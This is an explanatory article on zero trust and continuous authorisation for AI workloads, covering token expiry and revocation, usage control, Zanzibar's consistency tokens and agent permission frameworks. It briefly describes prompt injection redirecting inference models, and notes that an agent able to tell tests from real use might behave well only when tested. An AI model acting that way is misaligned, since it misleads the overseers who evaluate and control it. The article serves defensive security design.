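# Zero Trust and Continuous Authorisation for AI Workloads

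## What zero trust means for training jobs, inference services and model repositories

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that decides each access on current information, and grants nothing because of network location or an earlier check. Under continuous authorisation, the system also keeps checking whether a permission still holds while it is being used. Engineers developed both ideas mainly for employees and laptops, but neither requires a human user, so they apply equally to AI workloads, which are training jobs, inference services, model repositories and the software processes that run them.

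A training job adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, by running data through it many times. Fine-tuning is training that starts from an existing model. The job has to read one or more datasets and occupy a block of processors, usually GPUs, for as long as it runs. It also saves checkpoints, copies of the weights that engineers can restart from after a crash. Most jobs connect to other services too, such as a scheduler, a logging system and a store of passwords and keys.

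An inference service loads finished weights to answer requests. It often takes input from strangers, and if the model works as an agent, it may also have access to a database, a mailbox or source code. A model repository stores weights and checkpoints and supplies them to other workloads. It does less than a training job or an inference service, but a single large download from it can expose everything a training run produced.

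A training job can hold its permissions for weeks. An employee will probably close a file the same day they open it, and the company can require a new login the next day. Nobody is sitting at a training job to approve a login prompt on a phone, so some of the standard advice on verifying people has no direct equivalent for it.

### Moving the checkpoint

Organisations have traditionally protected their networks with a single check, such as a firewall or a login, and trusted everyone who passed it. An intruder who gets past the check can then move from machine to machine. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), also known as SP 800-207, is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication on which most later guidance builds. It compares this approach to an airport, where passengers pass one security check and everybody near the gates is then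 trusted, and calls the area behind the checkpoint an implicit trust zone. Zero trust shrinks the zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting. The checkpoint still can't apply any policy to what happens beyond it, a limit that Rose and colleagues acknowledge and that matters a good deal for AI.

The Jericho Forum was already publicising the weaknesses of the network edge in 2004, before John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. The best-known early deployment is Google's BeyondCorp, which the company began in 2010 to replace its virtual private network (Saltonstall, 2017, *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*). *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes moving corporate applications onto the internet so that Google no longer needed a privileged internal network.

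Rose and colleagues define zero trust around "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender treats as already compromised. Least privilege means the minimum access that a task requires. Their seven tenets differ, however, on when the requester must be checked. Under one, access is granted per session, and the check may have happened only "sometime recently". Another describes constant reassessment, in which policy sets the triggers for a new check, such as a timer, a request for a new resource or odd behaviour.

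Whether access is checked once at the start of a session or throughout it hardly matters when a person's session lasts half an hour, but it matters a great deal for a training job. A lab could call a three-week run one session, check it only at launch and claim to satisfy the per-session tenet. That reading is strained, since Rose and colleagues also call for evaluation to continue throughout the session. But they leave the frequency to whoever writes the policy, and they expect that person to balance security against availability, usability and cost.

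### One request from start to finish

Every zero-trust design has a policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow an access, and a policy enforcement point, the component in the path of the access that carries out the decision. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point in two. A policy engine applies the rules, and a policy administrator opens and closes connections accordingly. Suppose a fine-tuning job needs to read from a dataset. In the design that places an enforcement point at each end of the connection, the request goes like this:

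1. The job tries to connect to the dataset store. A small program running beside the job, the local half of the enforcement point, intercepts the attempt and forwards it to the policy administrator.
2. The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine gathers what it needs: the job's identity and attributes, the dataset's requirements, the condition of the machines, reports of current attacks, perhaps a history of what the job has done lately.
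4. The policy engine applies the rules to all this, and logs its decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sets up a channel between the local program and a gateway in front of the dataset store, for example by sending both of them a session key. If the answer is no, no channel opens.
6. Encrypted data flows from the store to the job. The policy administrator can still close the channel, on a time-out or after a security alert.

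Continuous authorisation depends on the ability to end an open connection, because a system that can only refuse new connections cannot withdraw access it has already granted.

*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (SP 800-207A; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) extends the scheme to software made up of many small services spread over several clouds. A network address does not reliably identify the caller there, because operators keep moving services between machines. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore base rules on service identities and enforce them in proxies, programs that relay a service's traffic. A "sidecar" proxy runs beside each service, and other proxies control traffic entering and leaving each cluster. Their sample rule lets one named service call another on a single port, using only a read command on one path. A rule that lets a fine-tuning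 job read a single dataset but not alter it would take the same form.

They also call for enforcement that cannot be bypassed, can be verified and does not depend on the application's code. This independence matters a lot in AI work because researchers often rewrite training code, and nobody should have to trust each new version to enforce its own restrictions.

Chandramouli and Butcher consider it too disruptive to authenticate services at every request, so services prove their identities when a connection opens, and operators keep connections short. How long a connection lasts depends on credential lifetimes, which vary widely between identity systems. Rules can still apply to each request that crosses the connection. In large training runs, GPUs usually exchange results over specialised links that bypass the host's ordinary network software and any sidecar. The whole block of GPUs therefore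 tends to form one implicit trust zone, with access checked at its edge.

### Identities, tokens and signing keys

None of this works unless the policy engine can tell which software is making a request. A workload identity is a verifiable identity that an organisation issues to running software instead of a person. Chandramouli and Butcher use the example of SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each workload a unique name in a document, usually a certificate, that other services can check cryptographically.

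An access token is a time-limited digital credential that its holder presents to use a resource. A signing key is the secret an issuer uses to create valid tokens, and copying it gives an attacker much more access than copying a single token. An attacker with a fine-tuning job's token for the dataset store can typically read that dataset until the token expires. If they have the issuer's signing key, they can create tokens for any job and any dataset that relies on that issuer, with any expiry date, and cancelling the old tokens one at a time does not stop them.

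A token is also useful only if the software receiving it checks it properly. Chandramouli and Butcher specify that this software must verify the token's signature as well as decode its contents, because anyone can write the contents. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes many current agent deployments as checking expiry inconsistently and accepting requests with no tie to an attested workload. Attestation is signed evidence about what software, hardware or behaviour is present, which another party checks. Red Hat sells software in this market, so it has a commercial interest in reporting these faults, but they are specific enough for an operator to look for.

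### A rule that reads attributes

Identity settles who is making the request. What they may do is a matter for the rules, and zero-trust designs lean towards attribute-based access control, or ABAC. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as deciding access by evaluating attributes of the requester, the resource, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. For a fine-tuning job *j* and a licensed dataset *d*, a rule might read:

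```
PERMIT j to READ d
IF    j.project is among d.licensed_projects
AND   d.licence = active
AND   j.owner = current employee
AND   j.risk_score < 70
AND   today is no later than j.approved_until
OTHERWISE DENY
```

A risk score is a number computed from signals about behaviour and circumstances, and access rules can use it as an attribute. The cut-off of 70 is arbitrary here, and building a score reliable enough to justify a cut-off is hard.

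In role-based access control, the older alternative, an administrator gives the job a role, such as "fine-tuning", that lets it read the dataset until someone removes the role. This is simple and easy to audit, and may be enough for stable arrangements, but it works poorly when conditions change. To express the rule above in roles alone, an administrator would need a separate role for each combination of project, licence status and employment status, and would have to move jobs between roles by hand whenever one of these changed. Under ABAC, the licensing department can update one value in one record without changing the rule, and the access decision changes at the next evaluation.

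The weak point is the "next evaluation". An ABAC rule gives the right answer whenever a component evaluates it against accurate records, but the rule does not trigger that evaluation.

### Three weeks on 4,096 GPUs

Suppose a fine-tuning job runs for 21 days on 4,096 GPUs, a little over two million GPU-hours in all. It reads a licensed dataset and writes checkpoints to a repository. At launch every condition in the rule holds, so the policy engine correctly permits the access. On day 9 the dataset's owner withdraws the licence, on day 12 the engineer who launched the job leaves the organisation, and on day 15 the job's risk score rises past 70.

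| Event | Value that changes in the rule | Time left to run | GPU-hours still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 9: owner withdraws the licence | `d.licence` | 12 days | 1,179,648 |
| Day 12: engineer leaves | `j.owner` | 9 days | 884,736 |
| Day 15: risk score passes 70 | `j.risk_score` | 6 days | 589,824 |

(The table counts from the end of each day.) Any one of these changes switches the rule's result from permit to deny. If the system evaluates the rule only at launch, it misses all three changes and the job runs to the end. The exposure window is the time between the event that should end an access and the end of that access. For the licence, it is 12 days, more than half the length of the job.

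Checking at every request would work better, but how much better depends on the permission. If the job fetches its dataset in portions, a gateway that applies the rule to each read will refuse the next portion once the licence record changes. Checkpoint writes come at intervals, so a check there takes effect at the next save. The scheduler assigns GPUs only once, so there is no later request to refuse, and a person or component has to take them back. Usage control, a body of theory about permissions that can end during use, developed around this sort of case.

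Engineers sometimes copy a whole dataset to local disks before a run so that expensive GPUs aren't idle while the data loads. In that case the gateway's refusal on day 9 has no effect, because the data are already on the local disks.

The sample rule is also too blunt. When a data licence ends, the job should stop reading the data, and depending on the contract, somebody may have to decide what happens to checkpoints that already reflect it. When an engineer leaves, the job lacks a responsible owner, but the departure is not evidence against the job, and the organisation may well still want the model. A flat denial could then idle 4,096 GPUs because a personnel record changed. The risk score may be a false alarm. These cases explain the interest in containment, a graded response that slows, restricts, suspends or ends a workload.

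### Who or what goes wrong

The withdrawn licence and the departed engineer are cases where permission remains after the reason for it has gone, with no attacker involved. Re-checking suits these cases well because the rule needs only an up-to-date record of the fact that changed.

A stolen credential is harder to guard against. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach, but a good zero-trust design prevents the attacker from spreading from there to everything else. If the thief uses the fine-tuning job's token, the project is right, the licence is active and the owner is still employed, so every factual condition in the rule holds. Only the pattern of use can reveal the theft. Where the infrastructure allows it, Rose and colleagues recommend a "contextual" policy engine, which takes recent history into account. It could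 flag a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly opens more than 100, to use their example. A fine-tuning job that began downloading other teams' weights would stand out in the same way, but a thief who read only what the job normally reads would not be noticed.

A malicious insider starts with legitimate access and a fair idea of what normal activity looks like. The worst case is an administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules, because the checks then run correctly but give the wrong result. Rose and colleagues offer only one defence against this, which is to log and audit every configuration change, and that may catch the insider afterwards.

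An attacker can also hijack software that remains fully authorised. Rose and colleagues described a version of this in 2020, in which an attacker tricks an automated agent into a task that the attacker has no permission to perform. They added that such agents may need only a simple access key where a person would face a stricter login. Inference services are badly exposed to this because a language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. A sentence planted in a web page or an email can redirect the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Attestation doesn't help much here, because it would confirm only that the approved model is running on the approved hardware, which is still true during the attack.

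The decision point is also a target, and it can fail without being attacked. Rose and colleagues warn that a whole enterprise may stop functioning if the policy engine becomes unreachable. An operator has to choose in advance between failing closed, which stops access when the decision service can't be reached, and failing open, which lets access continue. If the system fails closed, even a brief outage halts a training run, but failing open gives an attacker a reason to cause the outage.

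SP 800-207 was not written with AI workloads in mind. Its discussion of threats treats AI as a tool for running the network, not as something to protect. Robert Campbell's 2026 preprint, *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, points out that SP 800-207 does not cover model artifacts, the origin of training data or attacks at inference time, and proposes separate controls for data, model supply chain, pipeline and inference. The criticism is fair, but the general framework applies to AI better than it might suggest, because SP 800-207 defines "resource" broadly enough to include a dataset and "subject" broadly enough to include a training job.

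Official guidance specific to AI is still being drafted. A draft outline from NIST (2026) would apply least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines" and mark that control as continuous across the AI life cycle. NIST planned to release the first full drafts in mid-2026 and final versions in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had a new name by 20 October 2026 but still offered the January outline as its latest draft. Vendors already have their own guidance, such as Microsoft's "Zero Trust for AI" reference architecture.

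Several kinds of evidence help show whether continuous authorisation works on AI workloads, and they address different parts of the question. A formal model can prove that a rule ends access when it should, provided the attributes are accurate and the enforcement point carries out the decision. The documentation of identity systems shows how quickly their designers meant access to be withdrawn, which is not always how quickly it happens. Studies of risk scores measure how often a score flags a harmless workload or misses a dangerous one on the data the researchers chose. Experiments on running jobs can establish cause and effect under laboratory conditions, and engineering measurements show how much delay and computing power each check adds. Deployment reports and audits show what organisations have actually installed, though the account often comes from the organisation itself or its supplier.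 Incident reports describe real failures, but they are a skewed sample because organisations seldom write up attacks that their access controls stopped.

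## Formal models of permission that changes during use

Usage control (UCON) includes in the model when a component should evaluate a rule, which the sample rule for the fine-tuning job does not specify. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) gives UCON's standard form.

Older models represent permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a subject (whoever or whatever wants access), each column is an object (what the subject wants to access), and each cell lists the permitted actions. An entry remains whether or not anyone is using it, and allows repeated access until an administrator removes it. In UCON, by contrast, a right is created when a subject attempts an access and the requirements are met, and it can end while the access is still under way.

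### Authorisations, obligations and conditions

Park and Sandhu sort the requirements into three kinds. The first kind, authorisations, are tests on the attributes of the subject and object, as in attribute-based access control. Most of the sample rule consists of authorisations, including the tests on the job's project, its owner and the dataset's licence.

Obligations are actions that somebody has to perform. A website might require users to keep an advertisement open while they are logged in. The person with the obligation can be different from the person who gets access. For example, a child's membership of a site can depend on a parent's agreement. A lab could similarly require the owner of a 21-day job to reconfirm it every seven days, and the job would lose its permission if the owner did not.

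Conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. Park and Sandhu admit that the categories are not always distinct. For example, an IP address could count as an attribute of the requester or as a condition about location.

The system can test any of these before the access begins, while it continues, or both. Attributes can also change because of the access itself, which Park and Sandhu call mutability. In one of their examples, ten people may use an object at once. When an eleventh arrives, the system lets them in, raises the count to eleven and ends the session that started earliest. Similarly, if a data licence allowed three full passes through a dataset, a counter would rise as the job reads, and the test would fail at the start of the fourth pass. A risk score is also partly mutable, since the job's own behaviour can raise it.

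The two rules that matter most here are short. Write *s* for the subject, *o* for the object, *r* for the right and ATT for attributes:

```
allowed(s, o, r)  ⇒  preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)
stopped(s, o, r)  ⇐  not onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)
```

Under the first rule, the system allows an access only if the test before use, preA, succeeds. Passing this test does not guarantee access, so an organisation can add further requirements. Under the second rule, the system revokes the right if the test during use, onA, fails. Park and Sandhu define a pure version of ongoing authorisation that lets everybody in and relies only on the second rule, but they expect most systems to use both.

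*Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control* (Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues) restates UCON in a temporal logic, which describes a system as a sequence of states and so gives "during use" an exact meaning. A later survey, *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022), also treats continuous evaluation as a basic requirement of usage control.

### The day-9 withdrawal

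For the fine-tuning job *j* and the licensed dataset *d*, the ongoing rule works like this:

1. At launch, every test in the sample rule succeeds, and *j* may read *d*.
2. Until the end of day 9, onA stays true and the job keeps reading.
3. The dataset's owner withdraws the licence, and `d.licence` stops being "active".
4. onA is now false, so stopped(*j*, *d*, read) follows.

In the model, the last two steps happen together and the exposure window falls from 12 days to zero. A real system cannot quite do this. Park and Sandhu write that the requirements must hold the whole time, but that a system will probably check them periodically, on a timer or after some event. They leave the details to whoever builds it. The real exposure window therefore has a limit of roughly:

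```
delay in updating the record + interval between checks + time to stop the access
```

If the permission record updates at once and stopping takes no time, a workload on 4,096 GPUs that is checked daily can use up to 98,304 GPU-hours after its permission is withdrawn. The maximum falls to 4,096 GPU-hours with hourly checks and about 68 with checks every minute. An alert that triggers the check would remove the wait for the next scheduled one, provided that the alert arrives.

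The rule also revokes only one right on one object. The job loses its permission to read the dataset but keeps its GPUs and can still save checkpoints, unless the tests for those rights also depend on the licence. This is much better than a denial that shuts down everything, but somebody has to write a separate rule for each right.

Checkpoints need particular care because withdrawing the licence has no effect on a checkpoint that has no attribute linking it to that licence. Park and Sandhu use "derivative object" for something created by a subject exercising a right, such as the usage log from playing a music file, and they argue that these objects need their own controls. A checkpoint that reflects the licensed data fits this definition well.

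UCON is also meant to cover data that has already left the server, such as a dataset on a training cluster's local disks. This requires a trusted monitor on the machine that holds the copy, but Park and Sandhu leave the monitor's design out of their model. Without a monitor, an ordinary file system on the cluster would continue to serve the data after permission was withdrawn.

### The gap between check and effect

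A permission check can be out of date by the time the access takes effect. Suppose a system approves a request at 12:00, queues it and carries it out at 12:05. If the permission ended at 12:02, the approval was correct but the action is unauthorised. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. More frequent checks shorten the gap between the last check and the effect, but don't eliminate it.

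Google faced a related problem in Zanzibar, which stores and checks permissions for services including Drive, YouTube and Google Cloud. The system holds more than two trillion access control lists and keeps copies in tens of data centres (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). A check that reads an old copy can give the wrong answer.

In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material. If a server applies the old list to the new version, Bob can read what Charlie wrote after Alice had shut Bob out. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Zanzibar prevents it with a consistency token, which they call a zookie:

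1. When Charlie is about to save, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit. Zanzibar checks the latest list and returns a token containing a timestamp later than every list change that came before.
2. The service stores the token together with the new text, in a single write that either succeeds completely or fails completely.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the token with its request. Zanzibar has to answer from a list at least as recent as the token.

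Bob's removal came before Charlie's edit, so any version of the access list recent enough for the edit also reflects the removal. The ordering also holds across different lists. If Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves documents into it, Zanzibar cannot apply the move without also applying the removal.

However, the token only sets a minimum for how recent the access list must be. If Alice removes Bob and nobody edits the document afterwards, the stored token is older than the removal, so Zanzibar may answer from a copy in which Bob still has access. A service that can't tolerate this can send the token that Zanzibar returned for the removal. Pang and colleagues chose not to use the latest list for every check because that would require slow synchronisation around the world. With this design, Zanzibar answered 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds and was available more than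 99.999% of the time over three years.

A model repository could store one of these tokens with each checkpoint. Suppose administrators remove the departing engineer from the repository's access list on day 12, and the job saves a checkpoint on day 13. The token stored with that checkpoint guarantees that a later check takes the removal into account, but a token stored with a checkpoint from day 11 gives no such guarantee. The tokens also wouldn't help much with the licence withdrawn on day 9, because withdrawing a licence doesn't create a new version of the dataset. The repository would have to send the withdrawal's own token with each later check.

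Organisations outside Google can use software based on Zanzibar's design, such as OpenFGA. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* describes the connection. A product can copy Zanzibar's way of storing permissions without offering the same tokens, so anyone adopting one should ask how it handles stale data.

### When the evidence behind a permission stops applying

Zanzibar tracks changes that somebody writes into an access list, but with AI agents, the reason for a permission can disappear while every list stays the same. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) calls UCON the closest ancestor of access control for agents, but says it lacked two things: a subject that chooses its own operations, and effects in systems that belong to other people. The difference is fairly small for a training job that runs a fixed script, but much larger for an agent that decides which experiments to run.

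Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes tying an agent's permissions to the evidence that justifies them. The model, ACCA for short, dates from November 2026. It separates two questions about each piece of evidence. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and unexpired, and it is applicable if the situation still matches the assumptions behind it:

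```
evidence e counts at time t  if and only if  Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X_t)
```

Here X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a lab evaluates version 17 of an agent, and the agent then rewrites its own prompts and memory to become version 18. The evaluation is still a valid record of version 17, but the lab may learn little from it about version 18. The evidence can also stop applying while the agent stays the same. In Shajari's main example, a developer tests a trading agent in calm markets, and the markets then become volatile.

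Qualifying evidence supports claims about the agent, such as "this agent trades safely without supervision". A policy then converts these claims into permissions. The principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, sets an authority ceiling, which is the most the agent may do. The effective envelope is the part of that authority that current evidence justifies. It covers, among other things, permitted actions, spending limits and whether human approval is needed. New evidence can widen the envelope up to the ceiling, but only the principal or an authorised governance process can raise the ceiling.

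Each envelope has an epoch number, which rises by one when, and only when, the envelope changes. This is unrelated to an epoch in machine learning, which is a pass through the training data. Every approval carries the epoch in which the system issued it, and the enforcement point rejects any approval whose epoch is not the current one.

Shajari illustrates this with a queued order. The system approves an agent's trade under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before a worker program submits the trade, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42, although nobody has edited the policy. A worker that relied on the earlier approval would still submit the trade, but an enforcement point that compares the epoch numbers rejects it. If the agent asks again, the system has to repeat the full authorisation under epoch 42 and can't just put a new number on the old approval.

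A queued checkpoint write would follow the same steps. Suppose a lab lets the fine-tuning job write to its shared repository because attestation shows approved firmware on every machine. The job gets approval to save a checkpoint under epoch 41, and the upload joins a queue. The manufacturer then announces a serious flaw in that firmware. The attestation is still authentic, but it no longer shows that the machines are secure. The policy narrows the job's envelope to allow writes only to a quarantined store, and the epoch becomes 42. When the upload reaches the front of the queue, the repository rejects it because it was approved under epoch 41. The job asks again and gets permission to save the checkpoint in quarantine.

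The quarantined store matters because simply rejecting a save could lead to a large loss of work. If the job saves every four hours and one save is rejected, a crash just before the next save would destroy nearly eight hours of work, or about 32,800 GPU-hours.

The epoch is also a crude signal. It advances whether the envelope widens or narrows, and Shajari keeps a single number for each principal-agent pair. A harmless change to one limit would therefore invalidate every queued checkpoint write. Separate numbers for each task might fix this, but the prototype does not include them.

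The epoch can also miss changes. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer withdraws clearance for one $8,000 order. The agent's general authority has not changed, so the epoch stays the same. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype also lacks this.

### Where to compare the numbers

The epoch number closes the gap between check and effect only if the comparison happens in the right place. Shajari describes several arrangements, including these four, which are applied here to the checkpoint:

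| Where the comparison happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| When the job asks to write | Approvals that are already stale; a later change has no effect on the queued write |
| Just before the upload worker calls the repository | Most stale writes, but the epoch can still change during the call |
| Inside the repository, as it accepts the write | Stale writes up to acceptance, if the repository knows the current epoch |
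| In the same database transaction as the write | Any stale write, if the epoch and the write share that transaction |

Large training jobs usually save a checkpoint as many separate files. It is probably best for the repository to compare epochs at the final step, when it registers the set as complete. If it compared them only as each file arrived, a change of epoch midway could leave it with an incomplete checkpoint. Once the repository has accepted the whole checkpoint, a later epoch cannot undo that.

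Shajari tested a prototype built on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, with a simulated broker. The prototype passed all 93 regression tests, which automatically check that code behaves as its developer expects. Forty-eight tests covered trading scenarios and 25 covered the core mechanism in isolation. The other 20 came from an early security-operations version, and Shajari excludes them from the paper's empirical claims.

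In one trading scenario, the market moved into conditions the agent had not been evaluated for. The agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, it lost permission to trade live, and the epoch went from 1 to 2. When the market returned to evaluated conditions, the agent regained its authority under epoch 3. As a control, a change to a dashboard's colour theme did not change the epoch. In the test closest to the queued-order case, the gateway rejected an approval from epoch 1 after the epoch had moved to 2, and the broker received no calls. But that test passed the old approval directly to the gateway, so it did not involve a queue or an outside broker with its own delays.

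These results show that the code does what its designer intended in one domain. Shajari developed the framework, the software and the scenarios, and has two pending patent applications in the area. Shajari acknowledges that ACCA has not been compared with competent alternatives. A fair comparison would use a well-built conventional system that re-checks permissions after relevant events, issues short-lived approvals and compares version numbers at the point where an action takes effect. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether ACCA would stop any stale action that such a system would let through.

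The evidence can also be misleading, because an agent that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. The results would be valid and applicable, yet the envelope would still be too wide. Shajari raises this possibility, but the prototype has no defence against it.

### Permission along a delegation chain

ACCA mostly follows one agent at a time, but agents also pass work to each other. Suppose a user delegates a task to agent A, which gives part of it to agent B, which gives a smaller part to agent C. If an attacker then takes over A, C's credentials are still valid, so a system that examines only C will probably allow C to call a protected tool.

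Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, also from November, address this case. They distinguish the delegated permission D, the most that C may do through this chain, from the effective permission E(t), what C may do at time t. Each delegation can only narrow the permission, so D never exceeds what every link in the chain allows. The effective permission is an intersection of three sets:

```
E(t) = D ∩ (what this branch's containment mode allows)
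         ∩ (what policy allows, given the state of C and relevant agents above it)
```

E(t) therefore always stays within D. A report that an agent has recovered may restore permissions the agent had lost, but can't create new ones.

Security events can affect permissions in both directions along the chain. In Khan and Syed's example, C may read and write a resource, but the policy makes only write access depend on A's condition. When a monitor reports that A is degraded, C can still read but can no longer write, even though nobody has changed its credentials.

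In the other direction, if C reads a document containing malicious instructions, the system can mark B's work on that branch for reassessment and put the branch into a "jail" mode, in which it may, for example, only read approved diagnostic files. B's unrelated tasks continue. The jail restricts the branch's permissions, but isolating its processes from the rest of the machine requires a sandbox.

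The system refuses a request if the policy requires a record of A's condition and that record is absent, too old or impossible to verify. This is a sensible default for a sensitive write, but Khan and Syed accept that it may reduce availability. For example, if C were a fine-tuning job and A the agent that launched it, a broken monitor on A could prevent the job from saving checkpoints all night.

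The paper supports the model with five stated properties and a table of worked traces, which are cases where the rules are applied by hand and the decisions recorded. It reports no measurements. Some of the properties follow almost immediately from the definitions. For instance, E(t) stays within D because the formula starts with D and only removes things. The properties and traces help check that the rules are consistent, but they can't show how often the system would contain a real attack or how much legitimate work it would block.

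Agent-ZTA and ACCA both make their decisions when an agent requests an action, so neither takes back GPUs that a training job already holds. UCON's stopped rule covers this case but does not specify how the scheduler would carry it out.

### Could an ordinary policy engine do the same?

A natural objection is that none of this needs a new model. A general policy engine, such as the widely used Open Policy Agent, evaluates whatever rules and attributes an operator supplies. An operator could supply the epoch number and the condition of agent A, and write:

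```
PERMIT job to WRITE checkpoint
IF    approval.epoch = job.current_epoch
AND   agent_A.state = normal
OTHERWISE DENY
```

Khan and Syed concede that a sufficiently expressive engine could use information about the whole delegation chain if given it. They say their contribution is to specify which upstream agents are relevant, how changes in security state are tied to links in the chain, and how the resulting policies limit what downstream agents may do. They add that attaching a "chain risk score" to an ordinary request would not count as a distinct mechanism.

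Shajari gives a similar answer, and allows that Open Policy Agent could make the individual decisions within ACCA. Another component would have to work out which evidence still applies, advance the epoch and compare epoch numbers when the action takes effect. Open Policy Agent might also be using outdated cached data.

The objection seems mostly right about what policy engines can express. The replies show that the attributes in the rule above are hard to produce, which is a good reason to specify the process carefully, but an operator could build that process around an existing engine. Extra attributes can't provide the comparison at the moment of effect, because a policy engine returns an answer and has no control over what happens next. The repository or database has to take part in that comparison. However, Shajari does not claim to have invented this part, and version checks of this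 kind are an established technique.

### What the models take for granted

All of these models need a decision point that works correctly and that an attacker cannot alter. Khan and Syed explicitly exclude attacks on the policy infrastructure, and Shajari assumes that the agent cannot change its own policy, ceiling or epoch. A malicious administrator could attack the infrastructure or change any of those three. UCON's tests are likewise only as reliable as the source of the attributes.

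The models also assume that every path to the resource passes through the enforcement point. This assumption is hard to meet in a training cluster, which has direct GPU links and local copies of datasets. If the job can write directly to the storage underneath the repository, it can bypass the epoch comparison.

Finally, the signals have to be accurate and arrive in time. Khan and Syed distinguish a decision that is correct given the system's inputs from one that is correct given what is actually happening. An attacker can exploit the difference by hiding a compromise. They can also fake evidence of one, so that the system keeps cutting an agent's authority and cancelling its pending work. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack and suggests requiring corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous, but has not tested that defence.

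Signals can be late even without an attacker. Suppose the dataset owner's notice arrives at the end of day 9 and nobody at the lab reads it until the end of day 11. During those two days the licence record is still marked "active", so UCON's ongoing test succeeds, and nothing prompts ACCA or Agent-ZTA to narrow the job's permissions. The job uses another 196,608 GPU-hours. Once an administrator decides to withdraw a credential, identity systems can add further delay before every service stops accepting it.

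## How identity systems withdraw access, and how quickly

A fine-tuning job reads its dataset by presenting an access token to the dataset store. To withdraw the job's access, an administrator must get the store to refuse a token it previously accepted. The token can expire, the store can check with the issuer at each use, or the issuer can notify the store when something changes. Most of the standards involved build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework for issuing access tokens.

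### Letting the token expire

Many access tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes the job's identity, its permissions and an expiry time into the token, then signs it. With a one-hour token, access ends like this:

1. The job proves its identity to the issuer and receives a token.
2. The dataset store checks the signature with the issuer's public key, reads the expiry time and serves the data. It does not contact the issuer.
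3. When the hour is nearly over, the job requests a new token. The issuer applies its rules again and refuses if the permission has gone.
4. The old token expires and the store stops accepting it.

This method is simple, and the store can keep working while the issuer is down. But if access is withdrawn one minute after a one-hour token is issued, the token still works for the remaining 59 minutes. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay but require more renewals. Microsoft tried them in Entra ID, its identity service, and found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

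SPIRE, the best-known software that implements the SPIFFE identity standard, withdraws access mainly by letting certificates expire. A SPIRE agent on each machine works out which workload each process belongs to, gives it a short-lived certificate, and renews the certificate well before it expires. An administrator can withdraw the identity by deleting the workload's registration entry, which stops the renewals, but the last certificate works until it expires.

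### Asking the issuer at each use

The alternative is for the store to ask whether a token is still good. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, also known as RFC 7662, standardises the query:

1. The job presents its token to the dataset store.
2. The store sends the token to the issuer, along with credentials of its own. Without that requirement, an attacker could submit guesses until one turned out to be a valid token.
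3. The issuer checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it and whether it is valid at this particular store.
4. The issuer replies that the token is active, usually adding its permissions and expiry time, or replies only that it is inactive.
5. The store serves the data or refuses.

If the store does this for every read, a revocation takes effect at the next read. This adds a network round trip to every read, so Richer lets the store cache the answer for a while. A store that caches answers for five minutes may accept a token for up to five minutes after it is revoked. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems turn caching off.

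Each issuer defines what "active" means, and the usual checks cover only the token. When the dataset's owner withdraws the licence on day 9, the job's token is still unexpired and unrevoked, so the issuer would probably report it as active. The store will catch the change only if it queries a policy engine that reads the licence record, or if the lab revokes the token when the licence ends.

### Why a revoked token can keep working

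OAuth has a separate standard for revocation, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013). The client, the software that holds the token, sends it to the issuer's revocation address. The issuer checks that it issued the token to that client, invalidates it and confirms the revocation. Issuers must support this for refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that clients exchange for new access tokens. The standard recommends but does not require the same support for access tokens.

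The dataset store takes no part in this exchange. If it uses introspection, its next query will show that the token has been revoked. If it only checks signatures, it can't detect the revocation and will accept the token until it expires.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed revocation mainly for cleanup, as when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and they say it is not generally meant to counter token theft. A hijacked job is unlikely to ask for its own token to be revoked. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a security tool or an outside identity provider ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. That would solve the problem of who may ask, but the issuer would still need a way to reach the stores.

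Entra ID does not offer the standard token introspection or revocation service, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the German security firm ERNW. Even after an administrator disables a user's account and revokes the refresh tokens, an ordinary access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

### Notifying the resource

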